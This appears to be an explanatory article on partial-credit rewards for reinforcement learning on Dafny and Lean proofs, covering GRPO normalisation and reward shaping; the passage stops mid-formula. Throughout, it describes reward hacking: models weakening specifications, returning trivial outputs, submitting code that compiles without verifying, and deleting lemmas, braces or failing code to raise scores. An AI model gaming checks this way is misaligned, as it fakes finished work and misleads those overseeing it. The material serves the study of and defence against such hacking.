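# Partial-credit rewards for machine-checked proofs and how models game them

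## Proof checkers as a source of reward

Partial-credit rewards are a method of training language models to write proofs that a computer can check. A program called a verifier decides mechanically whether a proof is valid, or whether a piece of code does what a formal statement requires. Reinforcement learning can use this accept-or-reject verdict directly as a reward, but a model then learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail. Designers therefore often give a smaller reward for failed attempts that seem closer to succeeding, for instance because they contain fewer errors or have more of the proof in place. A model can learn to collect that smaller reward without getting any closer to a proof.

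Verifiers come in two main styles. Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) check programs and pass most of the logical work to an automatic solver. Lean is an interactive theorem prover, where the user writes out the proof step by step and Lean checks each step. Both mathematicians and programmers use it.

### How Dafny checks a program

A verified program has three parts. The specification states what the program must guarantee, chiefly through preconditions (what must hold when other code calls it) and postconditions (what must hold when it returns). The implementation is the code that runs. The proof annotations are added statements that help the verifier connect the two. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate the split with a search through an array. With the names changed, it looks like this:

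```
method Search(arr: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  // the specification: three postconditions
  ensures 0 <= pos <= arr.Length
  ensures pos < arr.Length ==> arr[pos] == key
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> arr[j] != key
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < arr.Length
    // the proof annotations: two loop invariants
    invariant 0 <= pos <= arr.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> arr[j] != key
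  {
    if arr[pos] == key { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The method searches for the number `key` and returns a position. The first postcondition keeps the position in range, the second requires that a returned position inside the array holds `key`, and the third requires that no earlier position does. If `key` is absent, the method returns the array's length. These postconditions don't affect the running program because the compiler omits specifications from the executable, as the Dafny reference manual explains.

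Dafny does not test the method on sample arrays. It turns the program into proof obligations, logical conditions that must all hold before it accepts. The Dafny user's guide gives the route: Dafny translates the program into verification conditions, then checks them with a tool called Boogie and an SMT solver, typically Z3. (An SMT solver decides automatically whether logical formulas, including ones about arithmetic, can be true together.) For the array search, the obligations come to roughly this:

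- Both loop invariants hold at the start, when `pos` is 0. The second holds trivially, because there are no earlier positions.
- Each pass through the loop preserves them. If the method has not returned, then `arr[pos]` is not `key`, so the second invariant still holds after `pos` goes up by one.
- The postconditions hold at both exits. When the loop runs out, `pos` equals the array's length, and the second invariant then covers the whole array.
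- Every array access is in bounds, and the loop terminates. Dafny works out the shrinking quantity, `arr.Length - pos`, without help.

Removing the two invariants leaves the program just as correct, but Dafny rejects it because the solver has no record of what earlier passes established. Ma and colleagues call writing such annotations the bottleneck in practice. A language model working in Dafny usually needs to find the few facts that let the solver complete the proof, rather than write a long proof itself.

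Acceptance is always relative to the specification. The Dafny tutorial is open about this: the tool proves that code matches its annotations, on the assumption that the annotations are right. Suppose someone removed the third postcondition above. The single line `pos := arr.Length;` would then be a complete, fully verified implementation, since it satisfies the first postcondition and leaves the second with nothing to check. (The verifier must also be sound itself. Gladshtein and Leino, in *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, point out that its output deserves trust only if the conditions it generates are faithful to the meaning of the language.)

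### How a proof proceeds in Lean

In Lean, the statement to prove is called a goal, and the user works on it with tactics, which are commands that transform or close the current goals. Goals that arise along the way are called subgoals. The *Tactics* chapter of Lean's official textbook has a five-step example. The task is to prove "p and q and p" from two assumptions, `hp` (that p is true) and `hq` (that q is true).

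| Tactic | Goals still open afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | `p ∧ q ∧ p` |
| `apply And.intro` | `p`, and `q ∧ p` |
| `exact hp` | `q ∧ p` |
| `apply And.intro` | `q`, and `p` |
| `exact hq` | `p` |
| `exact hp` | none |

The number of open goals goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. It rises twice even though every step in the proof is needed, so a reward based only on the number of open goals would penalize good steps.

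Authors can also add their own subgoals. The `have` tactic introduces an intermediate statement, which the author proves and then uses. A lemma serves the same purpose but is a separate, named result. The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without a proof and produces only a warning, so an automatic reward has to include a check for it.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe two layers of checking. Lean first processes the tactics one at a time and records the resulting goals and any errors. A small trusted core, the kernel, then checks the finished proof as a whole. Kim and Yun note that a tactic that raises no error is a sound step, even if the proof is never completed. But a sound step may not be useful. In one textbook example, a tactic replaces the 3 in the goal 2 + 3 = 5 with an arbitrary number x. Lean accepts the tactic,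 but the new goal, 2 + x = 5, cannot be proved.

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Tan's MIT thesis on training models in Dafny, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a reference answer token by token. Reinforcement learning rewards any proof that passes, even one that looks nothing like the reference. The simplest scoring rule is the pass-or-fail reward, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the whole submission and 0 otherwise. A program that is only one invariant short of a proof therefore scores 0, the same as a program that Dafny cannot parse.

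Training also needs a baseline, some idea of how well the model should have done on this problem. Older algorithms such as PPO train a second model to predict the reward, and Tan explains why that works badly here: it is hard to predict from half a proof whether the verifier will accept the whole. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of the work on this subject, drops the second model. It samples a group of G attempts at the same problem and compares them with each other. If attempt i has reward $r_i$, its group-relative advantage is

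$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.) In the basic algorithm every token of the attempt receives the same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely in future and a negative value makes them less likely.

If one of eight attempts verifies, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four of the eight verify, each success gets an advantage of 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the general rule that a success's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which seems desirable for difficult proofs, provided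 at least one attempt succeeds.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a group adds nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. Many training runs also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. This penalty still moves the model when the advantages are zero, but it carries no information about which attempt was better (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, 2026).

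How often does this happen? If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all G fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of a mixed group, the only kind that teaches anything, as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight:

| Success rate per attempt | All eight fail | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
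| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. With eight attempts at each of 100 problems, only about eight problems produce any learning signal. Sampling more helps only slowly, because it takes 69 attempts at a problem to have an even chance of at least one success.

These figures assume that all problems are equally hard. Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, which yields more all-failed groups at the same average success rate because the failures concentrate on the hard problems. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) gives an example from ordinary programming, without proofs. On a set of short Python tasks, 83% of attempts scored zero. If the tasks were equally hard, about 48% of groups would have no signal with groups of four, the size in that paper's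 worked example, but the measured share was 74%.

Success rates near 1% are realistic for proofs. In Tan's first experiment, an untrained model with 7 billion parameters averaged a reward of 0.022 on held-out Dafny problems, where a verified program earned 1 and a program that merely compiled earned 0.1. At most 2.2% of its attempts can have verified, so at least 84% of groups of eight would contain no success. The figures are similar for hard problems in informal mathematics. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) used a set of problems on which a small vision-language model got 3.6% of attempts right, and at the start of training 85–97% of groups were entirely wrong. He et al. trained on problems of intermediate difficulty, chosen to give a good mix of outcomes, and still found complete collapse in 28–45% of training batches.

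There are other responses to this besides partial credit. Tan's runs use a refinement of GRPO that discards groups with equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. He et al. instead add invented reward values to a collapsed group's statistics to make the standard deviation nonzero, which raised accuracy by 4–6 percentage points over plain GRPO. But in an all-failed group, every real attempt still gets the same negative advantage, so a near miss ranks no higher than gibberish. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that its baseline methods stayed at zero on the test set, whereas mixing in easier problems worked with only a right-or-wrong reward. That is an alternative where easier problems of the right kind exist. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this sort of training, calls the other standard remedy a reward with a range.

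### Four families of partial credit

Partial credit is any reward for a submission that the verifier has not fully accepted. Verifiers produce plenty of material for it, since a rejection normally arrives with a list of what went wrong and where. Existing schemes fall into four families:

- Errors. The reward rises as the verifier reports fewer errors, or when the code at least compiles. Tan's 0.1 for a program that builds belongs here.
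- Obligations. The reward is the share of proof obligations that the submission discharges. Ma and colleagues use a weighted version.
- Steps. The reward goes to individual tactics that Lean accepts, even when the proof as a whole fails. This is Kim and Yun's approach.
- Lemmas and subgoals. The model breaks the theorem into smaller statements and earns reward for good decompositions or for the pieces it proves. Tan describes one such system, Goedel-Code-Prover, which scores proposed decompositions with a measure of progress.

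Any of these can break the tie in a group where every attempt fails. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. If seven attempts score 0 and one earns 0.1 for compiling, that attempt's advantage is about 2.65, exactly what a full proof would have received in its place. Making the partial reward smaller therefore doesn't reduce its effect, at least in groups where nothing verifies, and on hard problems those are most of the groups. If one attempt does verify, and the rewards are 1, 0.1 and six zeros, the proof gets an advantage of about 2.63 and the program that only compiled gets −0.11.

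The checker's verdict is hard to fake, but on difficult problems it is nearly always 0, which gives the model nothing to learn from. A graded score differs from one failed attempt to the next, so training almost always has something to work with, but the score measures something other than whether the proof is valid. Code that compiles may be nowhere near correct. A program that meets nine of its ten proof obligations may have met only the easy ones, and the accepted tactic that turned 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5 led towards a dead end. Some forms of added reward provably leave the best strategy unchanged, but ad hoc scores rarely meet the conditions for this. Even so, Ma and colleagues measured more verified programs with a graded reward than with a pass-or-fail one.

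### Gaming the verdict and gaming the partial credit

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. With verifiers, it takes two forms that need different defences.

A model games the verdict when it gets the verifier to accept something worthless. It can weaken a postcondition until it is trivially true, strengthen a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, or insert an assumption in place of a proof. It can also exploit a specification that was already too weak, without changing it. Tan observed this last method in training, on a task whose postcondition required only a non-negative result. The model returned 0, which Dafny correctly accepted as meeting the specification, and received the full reward.

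A model games partial credit when it raises its graded score with submissions that the verifier still rejects. This also happened in Tan's logged outputs from five validation problems in the same run, where the model drifted towards programs that compile but do not verify, which score 0.1 each. Other cases are predictions. Ma and colleagues warn that if all kinds of obligation carried equal weight, a program that compiles and has trivially true invariants, but does not prove its postcondition, would score about as well as one that proves the postcondition for a simple case. They chose their weights to prevent this and do not report any model learning to do it.

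The usual way to protect the verdict is an integrity audit, which checks separately from the verifier that the specification is unchanged and that nothing was assumed instead of proved. The audit catches tampering, but it would not have caught the program that returned 0, because the fault there was in the task. It also doesn't stop models from gaming partial credit. A program that compiles but proves nothing passes the audit because it hasn't changed the specification or assumed any lemmas, so the score itself has to be designed not to reward such programs.

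## When added reward changes what a model learns to do

Reward shaping adds reward to a basic signal to speed up learning. Both the practice and its failures long predate language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. Half of each circle headed roughly towards the goal, so each lap earned more reward.

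Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1. Going forward and back therefore gives a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely, whereas reaching the goal ends the rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) have a similar example, in which a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball vibrates against it and never tries to score.

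Suppose a designer gives a model 1 point for every goal it closes in Lean and subtracts nothing for opening one. The model could earn points by using `have` to introduce the statement 1 = 1, proving it, and repeating until it runs out of space. This is a prediction from the scoring rule, and no one has reported this hack from training.

### Paying for the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids these loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s', the added reward is

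$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. With γ = 1, there is no discounting and the added reward is the change in potential.

In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row still give a bonus of 3 for each step forward, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back therefore earns no net bonus and gives a total reward of -2, the same as without the bonus.

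Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, unchanged. They also proved that a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The proof comes down to a sum. Suppose an attempt passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Its total bonus, with discounting, is

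$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent enters that state and subtracted when it leaves. Only the first and last potentials remain. The first is the same for every attempt at a given problem, so if the last is always zero, every attempt receives the same total bonus and the attempts keep the ranking they had under the original reward.

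According to Klassen's slides, potential-based shaping shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. For language models, this is more useful than preserving only the best policy, because no model in training is anywhere near it. The potential doesn't have to be accurate either. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds for any potential function, even if the designer keeps changing it during training. Wiewiora (2011) explains that, for several standard algorithms, learning with a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as using the potentials as initial estimates of how good each state is, which experience can then correct.

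### What happens at the end of an attempt

The condition that the last potential is zero is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the theorem fails without it when attempts can end in more than one state. Suppose an agent can finish in either of two places:

| Final state | Original reward | Potential | Total with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
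| First | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The agent should choose the second, but Grześ calculates that with the bonus it chooses the first for any γ above 10/99. The bonus has the form that Ng and colleagues prescribed, but it changes the agent's choice because the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the agent stops.

Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the final step. That doesn't work, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. The rule that works is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state the attempt stops, so the last step takes back all the bonus the agent gained by reaching a high potential. The rule also applies when a step limit ends the attempt, such as when a model runs out of tokens halfway through a proof. If another attempt passes through the same state and continues, the state can keep its normal potential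 in that attempt.

(A nonzero final potential does no harm if it is the same for every possible ending. Klassen's row of positions has only one goal, with a potential of 9, and the bicycle still learns to go there. Proof attempts can end in countless ways, so this exception rarely helps.)

### Open goals as a potential

For a Lean proof, one natural potential is minus the number of open goals. A finished proof then has potential 0, and everything else is negative. Here is the five-step proof of "p and q and p" again, with γ = 1:

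| Tactic | Open goals afterwards | Potential | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | −1 | |
| `apply And.intro` | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| `exact hp` | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| `apply And.intro` | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| `exact hq` | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| `exact hp` | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Each split reduces the reward by 1, even though the proof needs it, but closing the extra goal adds the 1 back. The total reward is +1, which is the final potential of 0 minus the initial potential of −1. The trick with 1 = 1 gains nothing here, because opening the trivial goal subtracts as much reward as closing it adds.

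Now suppose the model gives up after the first tactic, with two goals open. Its bonus so far is −1. Under Grześ's rule, the potential at the stopping point counts as 0 instead of −2, which adds 2 and brings the total to +1. The abandoned attempt therefore gets the same total bonus as the complete proof. The guarantee requires adding this 2 even when the model gives up, because only the verifier's reward is supposed to separate the two attempts.

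Safe shaping therefore doesn't help the basic form of GRPO, which uses one total reward per attempt and subtracts the group's mean. If every attempt's total rises by 1, the mean rises by 1 too, and the advantages don't change. A group of eight failures still has eight equal rewards, so the model still learns nothing from it. Safe shaping can only help an algorithm that credits individual steps, because the timing of the bonus then matters.

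### Credit that a failed attempt keeps

Most partial credit for proofs therefore breaks the rule, and has to. Tan paid 0.1 for a Dafny program that compiled but did not verify. Ma and colleagues give an honest failed submission a score between 0 and 1 and a verified one between 2 and 3. In both schemes the score arrives at the end, and the failed attempt keeps it. That is a nonzero potential in a final state, the term that Grześ's rule removes. A designer who wants to rank failed attempts by their totals needs those totals to differ, and the guarantee needs them to be equal. (Credit for individual tactics doesn't escape the problem. Kim and Yun read their version as an approximation to potential-based shaping and explicitly claim no guarantee.)

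Giving the credit only once removes the loop but doesn't restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this distinction for rewards that language models write for other agents. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which attempts earn the most reward. Bonuses on every step are worse because they can favour long attempts or delayed endings.

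Even without the guarantee, the best possible policy is still to write the proof, provided a valid proof exists and a full proof earns more reward than any partial answer. Tan's rewards and those of Ma and colleagues both satisfy this, so a perfect prover would behave the same with or without partial credit. But partial credit changes the ranking of imperfect policies. For example, one model might prove 5% of its problems and otherwise write code that doesn't compile, while another always writes a trivial program that compiles but never proves anything. Rewarding only the verdict ranks the first model higher, 0.05 to 0. Adding a reward of 0.1 for compiling ranks the second higher, 0.1 to 0.05. Training moves a model between policies of roughly this quality, so changing their ranking can do damage.

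### When a safe partial answer beats a real attempt

The same comparison works for a single problem. Suppose the model can give a safe answer that reliably earns partial credit c. Alternatively, it can make a real attempt, which earns R with probability p and otherwise earns c', the credit for a failed real attempt. The real attempt has the higher expected reward if

$$pR + (1-p)\,c' > c$$

which, as long as R is larger than c', rearranges to

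$$p > \frac{c - c'}{R - c'}$$

Four cases show how the threshold moves:

| Scheme | c | c' | R | Real attempt pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling earns 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| As above, but half of failed real attempts compile | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 5.3% |
| Graded score plus a bonus of 2 for verifying | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3 | 18.5% |
| As above, without the bonus | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 71.4% |

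The first row uses Tan's reward values. In Tan's first experiment, at most 2.2% of the untrained model's attempts verified, well below the first two thresholds. On a typical problem, writing a program that only compiled therefore had a higher expected reward than trying to write one that verified. Success rates vary a lot between problems, so the easy ones would still have been worth attempting.

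The third row fits the scale that Ma and colleagues use, although the 0.8 and 0.3 are invented for illustration. A safe program that meets all the easy obligations and leaves only the hard one can score higher than a failed real attempt, because a half-finished algorithm with a wrong invariant may fail several obligations at once. The fourth row shows the effect of the bonus for full verification. Without it, the model would need to succeed more than seven times in ten before a real attempt earned more reward on average than the safe program.

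The threshold depends on the difference in reward between the safe answer and a failed real attempt, so generous partial credit isn't a problem in itself. If both earn 0.8, the threshold is zero and the model loses no reward by trying. This suggests that designers should worry less about how much partial credit they give than about which failed attempts receive it.

Resubmission rules also matter. In Ma and colleagues' environment, the model has up to 20 turns, can submit more than once, and keeps its best score. It can submit the safe answer first and then try for the proof, so a failed attempt uses up turns but doesn't lower its score. The inequality applies most directly when the model gets only one submission.

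Ma and colleagues warn that a model whose attempts mostly score near zero may learn never to submit, so they give a reward of −1.5 for not submitting. With c = −1.5, the threshold for submitting is negative for any honest attempt, so submitting one is always better than submitting nothing.

### Why a small bonus is no protection

Making the partial credit tiny doesn't work as a defence under GRPO, because GRPO rescales the rewards before training on them. It would work if training used the rewards unchanged. By the inequality, if compiling earned 0.001 instead of 0.1, a real attempt would be worth making at any success rate above 0.1%.

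Take a group of G attempts in which one earns b and the rest earn 0. The mean is b/G, and the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The advantage of the one attempt is

$$\frac{b - b/G}{b\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

The size of the bonus cancels out, so 0.1 for compiling and 1 for a full proof both came to about 2.65 in the earlier groups of eight, and 0.001 would do the same. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives 2.47 for any bonus.) If every attempt in a group fails and the attempts differ only in their partial scores, multiplying all the scores by the same number changes nothing. The exception is a bonus so small that it is comparable to the constant in the denominator, often about a millionth.

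Partial credit counts for much less once another program in the group verifies. Ma and colleagues calculate a program's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the standard deviation. On their scale, a program that scores 0.8 in a group with seven scores of 0.3 gets an advantage of 2.65. If a verified program scoring 3 replaces one of those seven, the advantage falls to 0.11.

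*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested this cancellation directly, though with agents doing household and online shopping tasks instead of proofs. In the household tasks, the reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure. Wang added a small bonus when the agent correctly predicted what it would observe next. The bonus was a difference between successive scores, so it looked like potential-based shaping, and it could total at most its coefficient, 0.1, over an attempt. However, the guarantee of potential-based shaping did not apply, because the score depended on the agent's own predictions. The final score also stayed in the total instead of canceling out.

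The household agents ended up predicting perfectly because they had found situations in which nothing surprising happened, but they used all 50 of their allowed steps and completed no tasks. Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and success ended at 1% or less each time. The largest advantages in groups where every attempt failed were also similar at all three settings, between 7 and 9. (They can exceed 2.65 because Wang's software normalises across all the steps in a group, up to 200 values.) The agents did not recover when Wang reduced the coefficient after the damage had begun.

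In a further run with the bonus, Wang's only change was to stop dividing by the standard deviation while still subtracting the group mean. Success rose to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without a bonus. This is good evidence that the division caused the collapse. But the bonus itself did not appear to help, since agents trained the same way without it reached 52.6%.

Wang also replaced the prediction bonus with random numbers of the same spread, which the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent did not get stuck at zero. So amplified noise does harm even when there is nothing to game, and a score that the model can control does more harm. A partial score for proofs has to rank failed attempts well, because GRPO applies the ranking at full strength however small the differences in score are. This is an advantage when the ranking is good, which may partly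 explain why the graded reward worked for Ma and colleagues.

Normalisation also raises the threshold for making a real attempt. Suppose that in a group of eight, four attempts give a safe answer worth 0.1 and four are real attempts worth 1 or 0. If no real attempt verifies, each safe answer gets an advantage of +1 and each real attempt gets −1. If exactly one verifies, that attempt gets +2.62, the other three real attempts get −0.56 each, and the safe answers get −0.24 each. The real attempts' advantages then add up to about +0.95, compared with −4 when all of them fail. When every possible number of successes is weighted by its probability, training favours real attempts only if p is above about 28%, compared with the 10% given by the inequality.

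Increasing R, the reward for a full proof, barely helps. Raising it from 1 to 100 lowers the threshold in the inequality to 0.1%, but lowers the threshold under normalisation only to about 25%. Most of the push towards safe answers comes from groups in which no proof verifies, so no answer in those groups receives R.

Dropping the division restores the 10% threshold and makes the coefficient matter again. In a group of eight, a lone bonus of 0.1 then gets an advantage of 0.0875, and a lone full proof gets 0.875. But the model also learns more slowly from good partial scores on hard problems. Wang's other remedy, discarding groups in which every attempt failed, brought success back only to 39.6%. It would suit proofs even less, because designers introduced partial credit for just those groups.

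## Rewarding fewer errors and code that compiles

The partial credit that is easiest to compute comes from the verifier's existing output. When Dafny rejects a program, it lists the errors. A training script can count them, or just check whether the code compiles, without needing a reference proof or interpreting the errors.

Jha, Wan and Chen (2025), in *Proof2Silicon*, used an error count to train a small language model that doesn't write Dafny itself. The small model edits the prompt for a larger, fixed model, which writes the program. Dafny checks the result, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. A program without errors earns a bonus. If it has e errors, the reward for the round is

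$$R = -0.2\,e - 0.5$$

Three errors give a reward of −1.1, and one error gives −0.7. On 100 DafnyBench tasks, GPT-4o solved 36% with verifier feedback alone, 44% when an untrained small model edited its prompts, and 50% after the small model was trained. Training accounts for six of the 14 percentage points gained, but the figures don't separate the effect of counting errors from that of the success bonus.

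A designer can also reward the change in the error count. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes a potential that falls with each compiler message, so removing two messages raises the reward as much as adding two lowers it. A model therefore can't gain by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same line, but unless the final potential is zero, it can still gain by removing the code that causes the errors.

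### Deleting a lemma that fails

Dafny checks each method and lemma separately. When a method calls a lemma, Dafny assumes that the lemma's postconditions hold. An unproved lemma therefore causes errors in the lemma itself but not in the method that calls it.

In this example, `Insert` is a recursive function that puts a number into a sorted sequence, and `Sorted` is true when a sequence is in order. The rest of the file defines both.

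```
method Add(s: seq<int>, x: int) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(s)
  ensures Sorted(r)
{
  r := Insert(x, s);
  InsertFacts(x, s);    // call to the helper lemma
}

lemma InsertFacts(x: int, s: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(s)
  ensures |Insert(x, s)| == |s| + 1
  ensures multiset(Insert(x, s)) == multiset(s) + multiset{x}
  ensures Sorted(Insert(x, s))
{
  // unfinished proof
}
```

Suppose Dafny cannot prove any of the lemma's three postconditions. It reports three errors in the lemma and none in `Add`, because the third postcondition is exactly what `Add` needs. If the model deletes the lemma and the call to it, Dafny reports only one error, which is that it can't prove `Add` returns a sorted sequence.

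| Version | Errors in the lemma | Errors in `Add` | Reward by Jha and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma unfinished | 3 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Lemma and call deleted | 0 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Two of the lemma's three postconditions proved | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

Deleting the lemma earns as much as proving two thirds of it, and is far easier. The same reward also discourages a model from writing the lemma in the first place. If a model starts with one failed postcondition and correctly adds `InsertFacts`, its reward falls by 0.4 and doesn't exceed the starting value until the proof is complete. In general, deleting a lemma raises the reward whenever the lemma contains more errors than its removal causes elsewhere. This is most likely for lemmas with detailed proofs, because each intermediate assertion can fail.

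An integrity audit doesn't catch this, because the specification of `Add` is unchanged and the program contains no assumptions. Ma and colleagues treat the statements of lemmas that come with the task as part of the specification, so a model cannot remove those. But it can delete a lemma that it added, and deleting a useless lemma is an ordinary part of writing proofs.

Counting only the errors in `Add` would make things worse. The unfinished version would then have no errors, and a model could state any convenient lemma, even a false one, and never prove it. A safer rule counts only the postconditions in the original specification, and treats one as failed if its proof relies on an unproved lemma. Both the unfinished version and the deleted version then have one failure, so deletion gains nothing. The price is that proving two thirds of the lemma gains nothing either. (Ma and colleagues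 use a related remedy, fixing the number of obligations before the attempt begins.)

### Errors that hide other errors

Dafny parses a program and checks its types before verifying it, and skips verification if either step fails. Removing one closing brace from the unfinished program above could therefore replace three error messages with one. This would raise the reward from −1.1 to −0.7 even though the code is worse, and a model that restored the brace would lose 0.4.

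The problem is more extreme for scores based on the share of failed obligations, because code that doesn't compile produces no failed obligations and a naive formula would give it full marks. Ma and colleagues give such code a score of 0. An empty file has no errors either, which is probably why Jha and colleagues add a large penalty for empty outputs. Timeouts also need separate treatment, because a solver that runs out of time may leave obligations without a verdict. Tan's thesis lists timeouts separately from verification errors.

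The simplest defence is to rank programs by whether they reach parsing, type-checking or verification, and to compare error counts only among those that reach verification. Any program that Dafny can parse and type-check then scores above any that it can't. A missing brace no longer raises the score, but deleting lemmas still can, because the program without `InsertFacts` still reaches verification.

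### Where deletion has actually happened

There appears to be no published case of a model deleting a lemma during training to lower a verifier's error count. That hack, like the missing brace, is a prediction based on the scoring rule. But models and search programs have learned to delete things in several similar settings.

The closest case involving a proof verifier is *Re:Form* (2025), in which models wrote specifications for working Dafny code. In one configuration, the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified. The share of specifications that verified rose, but their quality kept falling because the models left out clauses that Dafny couldn't verify and wrote trivial ones instead. *Re:Form* also tested an additional reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. To earn it, the preconditions had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and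 the postconditions had to imply the reference's. This stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate.

So deletion to earn a verifier's reward has been observed, but here the model gamed the verdict rather than a partial score, which it could do because it was writing the specification. When the task supplies the specification, an audit can block this kind of deletion, but helper lemmas have no such protection.

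In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) observed deletion on a much larger scale with an ordinary C++ compiler. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to repair code that did not compile. A larger language model judged whether each repair was a genuine fix or had merely deleted the faulty code. The full reward gave 0.5 for a genuine fix and another 0.5 if that fix also compiled. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues set the reward for a genuine fix to zero, so only compiling counted.

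| Training | Repairs that compile | Genuine fixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Reward for compiling only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Reward for genuine fixes and compiling | 81.9% | 70.8% |

With the compile-only reward, 96% of the successful compilations came from deleting code. The untrained model produced genuine fixes half the time, and training almost completely destroyed that ability. This is strong evidence of how a model behaves when compiling earns the whole reward. In proof training, compiling earns only part of the reward, so the pressure to game the compiler is weaker on problems where the model can sometimes reach a full proof. On problems where it never does, attempts again differ in reward only by whether they compile.

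When the judge's weight was 0.9 for a genuine fix, the results were close to those of the full reward. When it was 0.1, only 33.5% of repairs compiled and 27.6% were genuine, both worse than with no training. The judge can make mistakes, but on 100 examples it scored about as well against a human consensus as the human experts did (0.602 against 0.592).

Automatic search finds the same shortcut without training a language model. GenProg, an early program-repair system, evolved edits to faulty code and kept the versions that did best on a set of tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) reports that GenProg made a sorting program return an empty list when the tests checked only that the output was in order. In another case, the tests compared the output with a file of correct answers, and one evolved version deleted the file.

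Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, works out exactly when deletion pays, for business plans written by a language model. Each plan is a chain of steps leading to a final value. Step i has a cost $c_i$ and a probability of success $p_i$, and the score works backwards from the end:

$$R_i = -c_i + p_i R_{i+1}$$

If someone removes step k and leaves the later steps in place, the plan's score changes by

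$$\Delta_k = \Bigl(\prod_{i<k} p_i\Bigr)\bigl[c_k + (1-p_k)R_{k+1}\bigr]$$

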